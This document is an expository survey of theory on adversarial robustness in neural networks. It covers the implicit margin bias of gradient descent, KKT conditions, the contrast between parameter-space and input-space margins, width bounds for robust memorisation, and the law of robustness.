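# Can gradient descent find robust neural networks when they exist?

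## Background: adversarial perturbations, margins and where gradient descent ends up

A neural network classifier is a function that maps an input, such as an image, to a label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces a loss, which measures error on a set of labelled training examples. Networks trained this way label new images accurately, but a tiny, well-chosen change to an image, called an *adversarial perturbation*, is usually enough to make the label wrong. The *robust radius* of a classifier at an input is the largest distance r such that no perturbation shorter than r changes the label. Lengths are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

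On some tasks, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. If two inputs with opposite labels lie close together, any classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere in the short gap between them. For this reason Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, argue that the role of the training algorithm can be seen only on data whose classes lie far apart. Yet trained networks remain fragile on such data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, gave the weights of a robust network for a family of datasets and proved that an idealised form of gradient descent ends at a fragile one on many of the same datasets.

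That result separates *expressibility* (whether some setting of a network's weights gives a robust classifier) from *learnability* (whether a training algorithm reaches such a setting from data).

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial perturbations through optimisation. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the shortest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with networks that included several small classifiers of handwritten digits, the image classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images.

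One of the digit classifiers had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and erred on 1.64% of test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (a length of about 1.6 over a digit's 784 pixels) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel (a length of about 2.8) caused no errors, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Perturbations computed for one network also misled others. Those computed for a classifier with layers of 200 neurons misled the 100-neuron classifier on 20.3% of digits. Some even misled networks trained on a separate half of the data, which is hard to explain if each network has merely overfitted in its own way.

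Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of the networks. In a linear function, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues also suspected a tension between making models easy to train and making them resist perturbation, and hoped that better optimisation methods might one day remove it. Why adversarial examples exist is still an open question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the theoretical work of the past decade as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

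### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a network with two layers. It takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns one number:

$$\Phi(\theta;x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}.$$

Each of the $k$ hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant $b_j$ (its bias), and applies $\sigma$, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is active at an input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The output weights $v_j$ combine the neurons' outputs into $\Phi$, whose sign is the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together.

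Theorists usually give inputs a length of about $\sqrt d$, the length of a vector whose $d$ coordinates are each of order 1. Two such inputs are at most about $2\sqrt d$ apart, so a perturbation of that order can always turn an input of one class into one of the other. The best possible robust radius is therefore of order $\sqrt d$. A network is robust if its radius is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$, and fragile if much shorter perturbations suffice to change its output. Some papers use inputs of length 1 instead. Multiplying their radii by $\sqrt d$ converts them to the scale used here, so 0.1 becomes $0.1\sqrt d$.

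For a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, call $y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ its score. The score is positive exactly when the label is right. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell(q)=e^{-q}$ for the exponential loss and $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$ for the logistic loss. Both fall towards zero as the score grows, and neither gets there. *Gradient flow* is gradient descent with an infinitely small step, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. It is easier to analyse than the real algorithm because the weights follow a smooth path. (The ReLU has a kink at zero, where the theory allows any slope between 0 and 1.)

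Now multiply every weight and bias by the same positive number $\alpha$. Since $\sigma(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\sigma(z)$,

$$\Phi(\alpha\theta;x)=\sum_j \alpha v_j\,\sigma(\alpha w_j\cdot x+\alpha b_j)=\alpha^2\,\Phi(\theta;x).$$

A network is *homogeneous* of order $h$ if multiplying its weight vector $\theta$ by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^h$; here $h=2$. Since $\alpha^2$ is positive, this scaling doesn't change the sign of the output, so the labels, the decision boundary and the robust radius at every input stay the same. Robustness therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, $\theta/\|\theta\|$. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous, with order equal to the number of layers, as long as they have no biases above the first layer and no skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer).

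### Where gradient flow ends up

Once every training point has a positive score, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite $\theta$, and $\theta$ grows without limit. The remaining question is whether its direction converges, and to what. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, together answered this, and much of the later theory relies on their answer.

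Take a homogeneous ReLU network and run gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss. Suppose that at some moment the total loss drops below $\ell(0)$, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the logistic. Then the loss tends to zero, $\|\theta\|$ tends to infinity, and $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges to the direction of a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

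A KKT point is a setting of the weights that meets the first-order conditions for a solution. The threshold on the loss ensures that the network classifies every training example correctly. All the terms of the sum are positive, so if the total is below $\ell(0)$, each term is also below $\ell(0)$ and each score is above zero. The theorem puts no condition on the width of the network, the starting weights or the layout of the data. It describes *implicit bias*, the tendency of an algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well.

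Minimising a norm may not look like maximising a margin, but here it is the same thing. Define the *parameter-space margin* as the lowest score on the training set after scaling the weights to length 1:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\, y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}{\|\theta\|^{h}}.$$

If we shrink $\theta$ without changing its direction until the lowest score is exactly 1, its length becomes $\bar\gamma^{-1/h}$. The shortest admissible weight vector therefore points in the direction with the largest margin.

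Why should gradient flow have anything to do with this margin? The exponential loss is dominated by the example with the lowest score, so $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is close to that score (within $\log n$). Lyu and Li therefore studied a smoothed margin, $\tilde\gamma=\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^{h}$. They split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens $\theta$ and a part that turns it, and derived

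$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ \ge\ h\left(\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|\right)^{-1}\left\|\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction turns. Because the smoothed margin is bounded above, there must be many moments when the direction hardly turns, and at those moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

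This argument shows that any direction to which the weights keep returning is that of a KKT point, but it does not rule out the weights circling among several such directions forever. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow does exactly that. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks built from the usual layers by proving that the path traced by $\theta/\|\theta\|$ has finite length.

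Later work loosens the assumptions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends both halves of the theorem to networks that are only nearly homogeneous. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves the KKT property for any training algorithm, provided the loss tends to zero and the gradients align with the weights.

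### The KKT conditions

The letters stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. For the problem above, a weight vector $\theta$ is a KKT point if there are numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, one for each training example, such that

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),$$

$$y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ whenever }\ y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ne 1 .$$

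The gradient $y_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is the direction in weight space that raises the score of example $i$ fastest. By the equation for $\theta$, the weight vector is a sum of such directions. The inequality $y_i\Phi\ge1$ repeats the constraint of the problem. The requirement $\lambda_i\ge0$ means that an example can only push the weights towards a higher score for itself. Since $\lambda_i$ is zero for any example with a score above 1, only the examples with a score of exactly 1, those "on the margin", contribute to the sum.

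For the two-layer network the equation for $\theta$ breaks up into one equation for each neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i .$$

Here $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$'s sum is positive at $x_i$, 0 if it is negative, and between 0 and 1 if it is zero. Every hidden neuron's weight vector therefore points along a weighted combination of training inputs. The theorem is useful because it lets mathematicians study all the KKT points for a given dataset without following the weights through training, which is far more complicated.

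An example from Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, is small enough to check by hand. The input is a single number, the training points are $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$, and the network has two neurons with fixed output weights:

$$\Phi(\theta;x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2).$$

Set both biases and the first neuron's weight to 0.5, and the second neuron's weight to $-0.5$. At $x=1$ the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and at $x=-1$ the outputs are swapped, so both scores are 1. The inactive neuron is at its kink in both cases. With slope 0 there, and with each neuron's weight listed before its bias, the gradient directions are $(1,1,0,0)$ for the positive point and $(0,0,-1,1)$ for the negative one. Adding half of each gives $\theta$, so $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.5$ and all the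 conditions hold. Between the two points the network computes $\Phi=x$, so its boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points, which is the best any classifier could do.

However, a KKT point may not solve the margin maximization problem. For a linear classifier, the problem is convex, so any KKT point maximizes the margin, but for a network with hidden neurons, a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. Lyu and Li's theorem is therefore weaker than their title, "Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks", suggests.

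### Two kinds of margin

The parameter-space margin measures how high the scores are for weights of a given length. Robustness depends instead on the *input-space margin*, which is the smallest distance from any training point to the decision boundary, or equivalently the smallest robust radius on the training set. The two margins are equal in linear models, which is probably why both are called "margin".

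A linear classifier through the origin, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, has to separate the point $(1,1)$, labelled $+1$, from $(-1,1)$, labelled $-1$. The shortest $w$ for which label times score is at least 1 at both points is $w=(1,0)$. Its length is 1, so the parameter-space margin is 1. The boundary is the vertical axis, which is also at distance 1 from each point. The vector $w=(2,1)$ labels both points correctly too, but label times score is now 3 at the first point and 1 at the second. Since $w$ has length $\sqrt5$, the parameter-space margin is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, which is again the distance from the boundary to the nearer point, $(-1,1)$. The two quantities match because a perturbation $\Delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\Delta$, which is at most $\|w\|\|\Delta\|$ in size and reaches that limit when $\Delta$ is parallel to $w$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is therefore $|f(x)|/\|w\|$,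 the formula that *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) gives for linear classifiers in general.

Even here, if the classifier has a bias term, the solution with the smallest norm may not be the most robust. If a point at $x=1$ has label $+1$, a point at $x=-5$ has label $-1$, and we classify by the sign of $wx+b$, the most robust boundary is halfway between them, at $-2$, which is 3 away from each point. But the pair $(w,b)$ with the smallest norm that gives both points a score of at least 1 is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which puts the boundary at $-1$, only 2 away from the positive point. This happens because the norm includes the bias as well as the slope, and the halfway boundary needs a larger bias. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same point in general terms, noting that the margin gradient descent maximises can be in an augmented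 space rather than the space of the training points.

Hidden neurons widen the gap between the score at a training point and the point's distance to the boundary. The score is the height of the function at that point, but the distance also depends on how steeply the function can fall away from it, and in a network the length of the weight vector does not fix the steepness. Lyu and Li state that the robust radius at a point is at least its normalised score divided by $\beta$, where $\beta$ is the greatest steepness of the network with its weights scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier through the origin $\beta$ is always 1, but for a network it varies with the weights, so a larger margin guarantees a larger radius only if $\beta$ does not grow along with it. In their 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, the parameter-space margin rose about two and a half times between epoch 935 and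 epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Over the same period, robustness on the training set improved only marginally or not at all for some perturbation sizes, although the models from both epochs were clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38.

An example by Vardi and colleagues shows that the two margins can even rank networks in opposite orders. There are $d$ training points, half labeled $+1$ and half $-1$, and the $i$-th point has $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The network has one neuron per point, with output weight $v_j=y_j$, and we compare two ways to set the hidden layer.

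| | Hidden weights $w_j$ | Bias $b_j$ | Every training score | Squared length of $\theta$ | Perturbation and flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $2x_j/d$ | $-1$ | 1 | $2d+4$ | nothing shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ flips a label |
| Network B | $x_j/d$ | $0$ | 1 | $d+1$ | length $2\sqrt2$ is enough |

Network B has the shorter weight vector, and hence about twice the parameter-space margin, but it is far more fragile. In 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of length 2.8 flips a label in network B, while the same label in network A withstands any perturbation of length up to 50. The difference comes from the biases. In network A they hold every neuron well below its threshold except at the neuron's own training point, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. In network B each training point lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons, so a small perturbation can slightly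 activate every neuron of the opposite class at once, and their contributions add up. Negative biases make the network more robust, but they also make $\theta$ longer, so minimising the length of $\theta$ penalises them. The example shows that a larger parameter-space margin is not by itself evidence of robustness, though it does not show that training ends at network B.

### The competing views

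One view is that the networks are too small. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that if a two-layer ReLU network fits noisy labels on random inputs with far fewer neurons than labels, it must be steep, whatever the size of its weights. Frei and colleagues argue instead that gradient descent is biased towards fragile networks. On clustered data, they found that it heads for a fragile network at any width, even though robust ones exist. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) argues that the problem is a mismatch between network and data, and that standard training (gradient descent on the ordinary loss, with no perturbed examples) can produce a robust classifier if the neurons suit the clusters. The remaining view is that robustness must be trained for, either through adversarial training, which uses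 the worst perturbation of each example within a fixed radius, or by directly enlarging the input-space margin, as *MMA Training* (2018) proposes.

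## The view that networks are too small: what it takes for a robust network to exist

If trained networks are fragile because they are too small, robust networks must exist above some size. One neuron per training example is enough for a robust network to exist, as long as no two examples point in nearly the same direction. Vardi and colleagues proved this by writing down the weights of such a network.

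### One neuron per example

Take $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, with any labels, and suppose that $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le cd$ for every pair, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Inputs at right angles to each other satisfy this for any such $c$, while two identical inputs would need $c=1$. Give the network $n$ neurons and set

$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{d(1-c)},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+c}{1-c},\qquad v_j=y_j .$$

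Since $x_j\cdot x_j=d$, neuron $j$'s weighted sum plus bias at its own example is

$$\frac{2}{1-c}-\frac{1+c}{1-c}=1,$$

and at any other example it is at most

$$\frac{2c}{1-c}-\frac{1+c}{1-c}=-1 .$$

The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Only neuron $i$ contributes at $x_i$, and the network outputs $y_i$, the correct label.

Now add a perturbation $\Delta$ to $x_i$. Each neuron's sum changes by $w_j\cdot\Delta$, which is at most $\|w_j\|\|\Delta\|$ in size, and every $w_j$ has length $2/(\sqrt d(1-c))$. If $\Delta$ is no longer than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$, no sum changes by more than

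$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d\,(1-c)}\cdot\frac{(1-c)\sqrt d}{4}=\frac12 .$$

Neuron $i$'s sum is therefore still at least $1/2$, and the other sums are still at most $-1/2$, so those neurons stay inactive. The output keeps the sign of $y_i$, so the robust radius at every training example is at least $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. This bound is conservative, because no sum can change sign until $\Delta$ is twice as long. With $c=0$ the formula gives network A, whose radius of $\sqrt d/2$ is twice the bound.

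No classifier could have a much larger robust radius than this construction. Two examples with opposite labels and inner product $cd$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)d}$ apart, so the robust radius cannot exceed half that distance at both. For $c=1/2$ the limit is $\sqrt d/2$, and the construction achieves $\sqrt d/4$.

The condition on $c$ is mild for random inputs, because random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a million inputs drawn uniformly at random from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues' bound implies that the chance that any pair violates the condition with $c=1/2$ is below $10^{-47}$.

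The resulting network is little more than a lookup table, though. Neuron $j$ switches on only where $x_j\cdot x$ exceeds $(1+c)d/2$, which is $0.75d$ for $c=1/2$. A new random input almost certainly has an inner product below $0.5d$ with every training input, so no neuron switches on and the output is exactly zero. The construction proves expressibility only on the training set and leaves open the harder question of whether robust classifiers exist for natural images, including new ones.

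### How small can a robust network be?

A network that only has to fit the labels can be much smaller than this. Earlier constructions fit any $n$ examples with a deep network that has 12 neurons per layer and about $\sqrt n$ parameters. *Robust memorisation* is the harder task of fitting every training label while keeping the predicted label constant in a ball around each training point.

The difficulty depends on the size of the balls relative to the distance between the classes. Let the *robustness ratio* $\rho$ be the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At $\rho=1$, two balls with different labels touch, so $\rho$ can range from 0 to 1.

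Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, worked out how this ratio limits the width $k$ of a network of any depth. If $k\ge d+6$, some network robustly memorises the data at any $\rho$ below 1. For smaller widths they proved two bounds. A suitable network exists for every dataset if

$$\rho\ \le\ \frac{0.15}{\sqrt d}\;n^{-2/(k-6)},$$

and for some datasets no suitable network exists if

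$$\rho\ >\ 4832\;n^{-2/k}.$$

Both bounds shrink as $n^{-2/k}$, apart from the small shift in the exponent. If the width stays fixed while the dataset grows, the achievable radius must fall towards zero, so the 12-neuron constructions cannot be robust on large datasets. If the width grows as $k=a\ln n$, then $n^{-2/k}=e^{-2/a}$, which doesn't depend on $n$. In this sense, a width logarithmic in the number of examples is both necessary and sufficient for a radius independent of $n$.

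Because of the constant 4832, the second bound rules out nothing at width 12 until $n$ exceeds $4832^6$, or about $10^{22}$ examples. The result describes how width and radius trade off as datasets grow, but it cannot show that a network trained on a real dataset is too narrow.

The factor $1/\sqrt d$ in the first bound also matters because, when the classes are about $\sqrt d$ apart, a ratio of $1/\sqrt d$ means a radius of order 1, which counts as fragile. A robust network needs a ratio that stays fixed as $d$ grows, and logarithmic width is not enough for that. Kim, Moon and Yun proved in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) that on some datasets the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2\min\{n-1,d\}$ neurons.

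Their argument is short when $n=d+1$. Suppose the $d$ points $e_1,\dots,e_d$ have label 1 and the origin has label 2, where $e_j$ has a 1 in coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the distance between the classes is $1/2$, so the balls have radius $\rho/2$. The first layer computes $k$ weighted sums of the input, and the network's output depends only on those sums. If a point $x$ in the ball around $e_j$ and a point $x'$ in the ball around the origin had the same $k$ sums, the network would give them the same label. So $x-x'$ can't lie in the null space of the first layer, which is the set of directions that leave all $k$ sums unchanged. These differences fill a ball of radius $\rho$ around $e_j$, so the null space must stay at least $\rho$ away from every $e_j$.

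But the null space has at least $d-k$ dimensions, so it contains a subspace with exactly $d-k$ dimensions. The squared distances from $e_1,\dots,e_d$ to that subspace add up to $k$, so at least one $e_j$ is within $\sqrt{k/d}$ of it. Hence $\rho\le\sqrt{k/d}$, or $k\ge\rho^2d$.

Kim and colleagues' constructions nearly match this width when there are more examples than dimensions. The constructions first project the data onto a well-chosen $k$-dimensional subspace. This shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. Balls with different labels stay apart as long as $\rho\le\frac25\sqrt{k/d}$, so a width of about $6\rho^2d$ is enough. When the balls are very small, the network can then divide the projected space into a grid of numbered cells, with each ball inside one cell, and memorise a label for each cell number.

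The number of parameters is less settled. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a term of order $d$ for the connections to the input, and it assumes $n\ge d$.

| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Enough for every dataset | Necessary for some dataset |
|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| from there to 1 | $n\,d^2\rho^4$ | $\rho^2d^2+\sqrt n$, and more as $\rho$ nears 1 |

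In the middle row, the network may mislabel a fraction of each ball, but the construction can make that fraction arbitrarily small. Robustness in the top row requires no extra parameters, because memorising $n$ arbitrary labels already takes about $\sqrt n$.

The range of ratios where robustness needs no extra parameters is tiny. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images and $d=3{,}072$ (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the top row ends at a ratio of about $7\times10^{-8}$. At $\rho=1/2$, the first layer needs at least 768 neurons, which is modest. The lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters at that ratio are about 2.4 million and 29 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the number actually needed is very uncertain.

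### The law of robustness

A second line of work measures robustness by steepness. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a function $f$ is the largest value of $|f(x)-f(x')|/\|x-x'\|$ over all pairs of inputs. If $f$ outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at a training point, the output has to change by 1 to reach zero, so the robust radius there is at least $1/L$. These papers use inputs of length about 1, and when the inputs are rescaled to length $\sqrt d$, the guaranteed radius becomes $\sqrt d/L$. A network with $L$ of order 1 is therefore robust, while $L$ of order $\sqrt d$ guarantees only a radius of order 1.

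Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that for $n$ random inputs with random labels, any two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits the labels has

$$L\ \ge\ c\sqrt{\frac nk}$$

for some constant $c$. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, and at that size the conjecture forces $L$ up to order $\sqrt d$. To bring $L$ down to order 1, the network needs about $n$ neurons, $d$ times as many. One neuron per example is then also sufficient, by the same trick as before: for inputs of length 1, the network $\sum_i 10\,y_i\,\sigma(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$ fits random data with $L=10$ on the sphere. If the conjecture is right, this lookup table is essentially the cheapest smooth fit.

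Bubeck and colleagues proved only parts of the conjecture. They proved the bound when there are about as many examples as dimensions, and a weaker version in which an overestimate of $L$, computed from the weight matrix, replaces $L$. They also built networks with $k$ neurons, for $k$ between $n/d$ and $n$, by assigning each neuron a group of $n/k$ examples with the same label. The steepness $L$ of these networks falls as neurons are added, but it is of order $n/k$ up to a logarithm, which is worse than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$.

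In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a much more general law. It applies to deep networks, and to nearly any other model with $p$ adjustable parameters. As Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates it, a model that fits $n$ noisy examples too well must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A two-layer network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ parameters, so this becomes the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$. A smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters, while about $n$ are usually enough to fit the data at all.

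The law has three conditions:

- The labels contain noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, then $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the model's mean squared training error falls below $\sigma^2$.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability that its value lies more than $t$ from its mean is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ is a constant of the input distribution. Smooth functions are thus nearly constant over most of the inputs, varying only by about $L/\sqrt d$. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere satisfy this.
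- The parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$, and the model's output changes smoothly with them.

The proof starts with a single function $f$ fixed before the data is drawn. Each label is $y_i=g(x_i)+z_i$, where $g(x_i)$ is the average label at that input and $z_i$ is the noise. To push the training error below $\sigma^2$, $f$ has to correlate with the noise, so $\frac1n\sum_i z_if(x_i)$ must be at least about $\varepsilon/4$. The mean of $f$ contributes almost nothing to this sum, because the noise averages out. The rest comes from the variation of $f$ around its mean, which isoperimetry limits to about $L/\sqrt d$ per example. The average of $n$ such independent terms has a typical size of $L/\sqrt{nd}$, and the probability that it reaches $\varepsilon$ is around $e^{-c'\varepsilon^2nd/L^2}$, where $c'$ is another constant.

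Because training chooses $f$ after seeing the data, the proof covers the parameter space with a fine grid, so that every function in the model is close to one on the grid. If the $p$ parameters are bounded, the grid has about $e^{p\log(\cdot)}$ points, where the logarithm depends on the bound and the grid spacing. The probability that at least one function on the grid matches the noise is at most the number of grid points times the probability for one function. This product is tiny unless $p\log(\cdot)$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

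For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 10 million parameters has $\sqrt{nd/p}\approx3.9$, and the ratio falls to 1 only at 154 million parameters. By this count, a typical CIFAR-10 network is too small by a factor of about 15. The bound's constant and its dependence on label noise weaken this conclusion considerably. The constant in Peter's version is $1/512$, which puts the proved bound below 1. Any function that fits labels of $\pm1$ on inputs of length 1 already has $L\ge1$, so the bound adds nothing. In addition, $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the noise. If a two-class version of the dataset had 1% of its labels flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ would be about 0.04, and the bound would shrink by a further factor of 25. The law does not apply to perfectly clean labels, but adversarial perturbations also fool networks trained on them.

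It is also unclear what value of $d$ to use. Real images probably occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space, and the $d$ in the law may then be the dimension of that region. If that dimension were 30, a smooth fit of CIFAR-10 would need about 1.5 million parameters, which many networks already have. The law is best read as describing how the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit grows with $n$ and $d$.

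### Arbitrary weights, heavier tails and classifiers

In 2026 several authors relaxed the conditions of the law. For two-layer networks, Shmalo removed the bound on the weights, which the original conjecture never had. The bound had seemed necessary because no finite grid can cover an unbounded space of weights. Shmalo covers the functions instead, using a fact about where ReLU networks bend.

Each neuron switches on along a hyperplane, and the slope of the network jumps there. At a typical point of that hyperplane all the other neurons are locally linear, so nothing can cancel the jump. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change slope by more than $2L$, so the size of each bend is at most $2L$, however large the original weights were. (Two neurons with enormous weights can nearly cancel each other, but then the function itself bends very little and has an equivalent description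 with small weights.) A finite grid over these bounded descriptions then does the job. For a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ neurons the result is

$$L\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(k+1)\log\big(C(k+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}} ,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. This is the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor. Shmalo also gives a network with two neurons per example whose Lipschitz constant is below 5, so the bound is tight at that end up to the logarithm. For widths well below $n$, whether any network attains $\sqrt{n/k}$ is still open.

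The argument depends on sharp bends in the activation function. It fails for smooth activation functions, where two neurons with huge opposite weights can produce a gentle function that cannot be written with small weights. The result does not extend to deeper networks either. Bubeck and Sellke had already built three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law, fitting noisy data with the same number of parameters and a Lipschitz constant far below the threshold. For deep networks, the law holds only when the weights are bounded.

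The next step was to relax the condition on the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang had dropped isoperimetry altogether in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), but their bounds are much weaker. For inputs from any bounded region, one is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which lacks the factor $\sqrt d$, and the other is of order $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Peter keeps the factor $\sqrt d$ for log-concave distributions, which are those whose density has a concave logarithm. Some of them have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

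In Peter's result, the original threshold holds only if $p$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about $61n$. Beyond that point the bound on $L$ falls off as $n\sqrt d/p$, and it drops to order 1 when $p$ reaches about $n\sqrt d$. The result then guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, instead of $nd$. Peter constructs log-concave examples in which this loss really occurs once $p$ is large enough, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. The number of parameters a smooth fit needs therefore depends on the tails of the input distribution, which nobody knows for images.

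All these versions use steepness, which is an awkward measure for a classifier. Multiplying a network's output by 100 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 100 without changing any label. A network can also be steep far from the data and still be robust at every training point. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the robust radius, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, averaged over the data distribution.

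They consider a finite set of classifiers, such as all the networks of one design whose weights have 32-bit precision, and let $p$ be the logarithm of its size. With 32-bit weights this is about 22 times the number of weights. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, $p$ is at least $n$, and even the best classifier in the set makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than that best possible error by $\varepsilon$, then, on the scale where inputs have length $\sqrt d$, its average robust radius is at most of order

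$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac pn} .$$

(The exact bound also has a second term, which stays constant as $p$ grows.) With $p$ close to $n$, the average radius is of order 1, and it can reach order $\sqrt d$ only if $p$ is close to $nd$. This form of the law bears most directly on adversarial perturbations. Like the original, it covers only classifiers that overfit, meaning they do better on the training set than any of the classifiers being considered could do on new data.

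### Enough parameters, and still fragile

All of these lower bounds show that below a certain size, every network that fits the data is steep or fragile. Above that size some robust network exists, but its existence does not determine whether training finds a robust network.

In some experiments, training does use the extra size. Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With one neuron per example, the steepest gradient they measured stayed roughly constant as the dimension $d$ grew. With only $10n/d$ neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$, as the conjecture predicts. However, they measured the gradient at randomly drawn points, while an adversary looks for the worst point. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider trained networks have larger average distances to the decision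 boundary and higher test accuracy.

Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which random-feature models remain non-robust, by its measure of sensitivity, no matter how many parameters they have. These are two-layer networks whose hidden weights keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. A different simplified model, which approximates a network by its linear behaviour near the starting weights, does become robust with about $nd$ parameters for some activation functions. The two models can have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from how the parameters are used. Vardi and colleagues also report experiments in which widening a fully trained network did not change the size of its adversarial perturbations.

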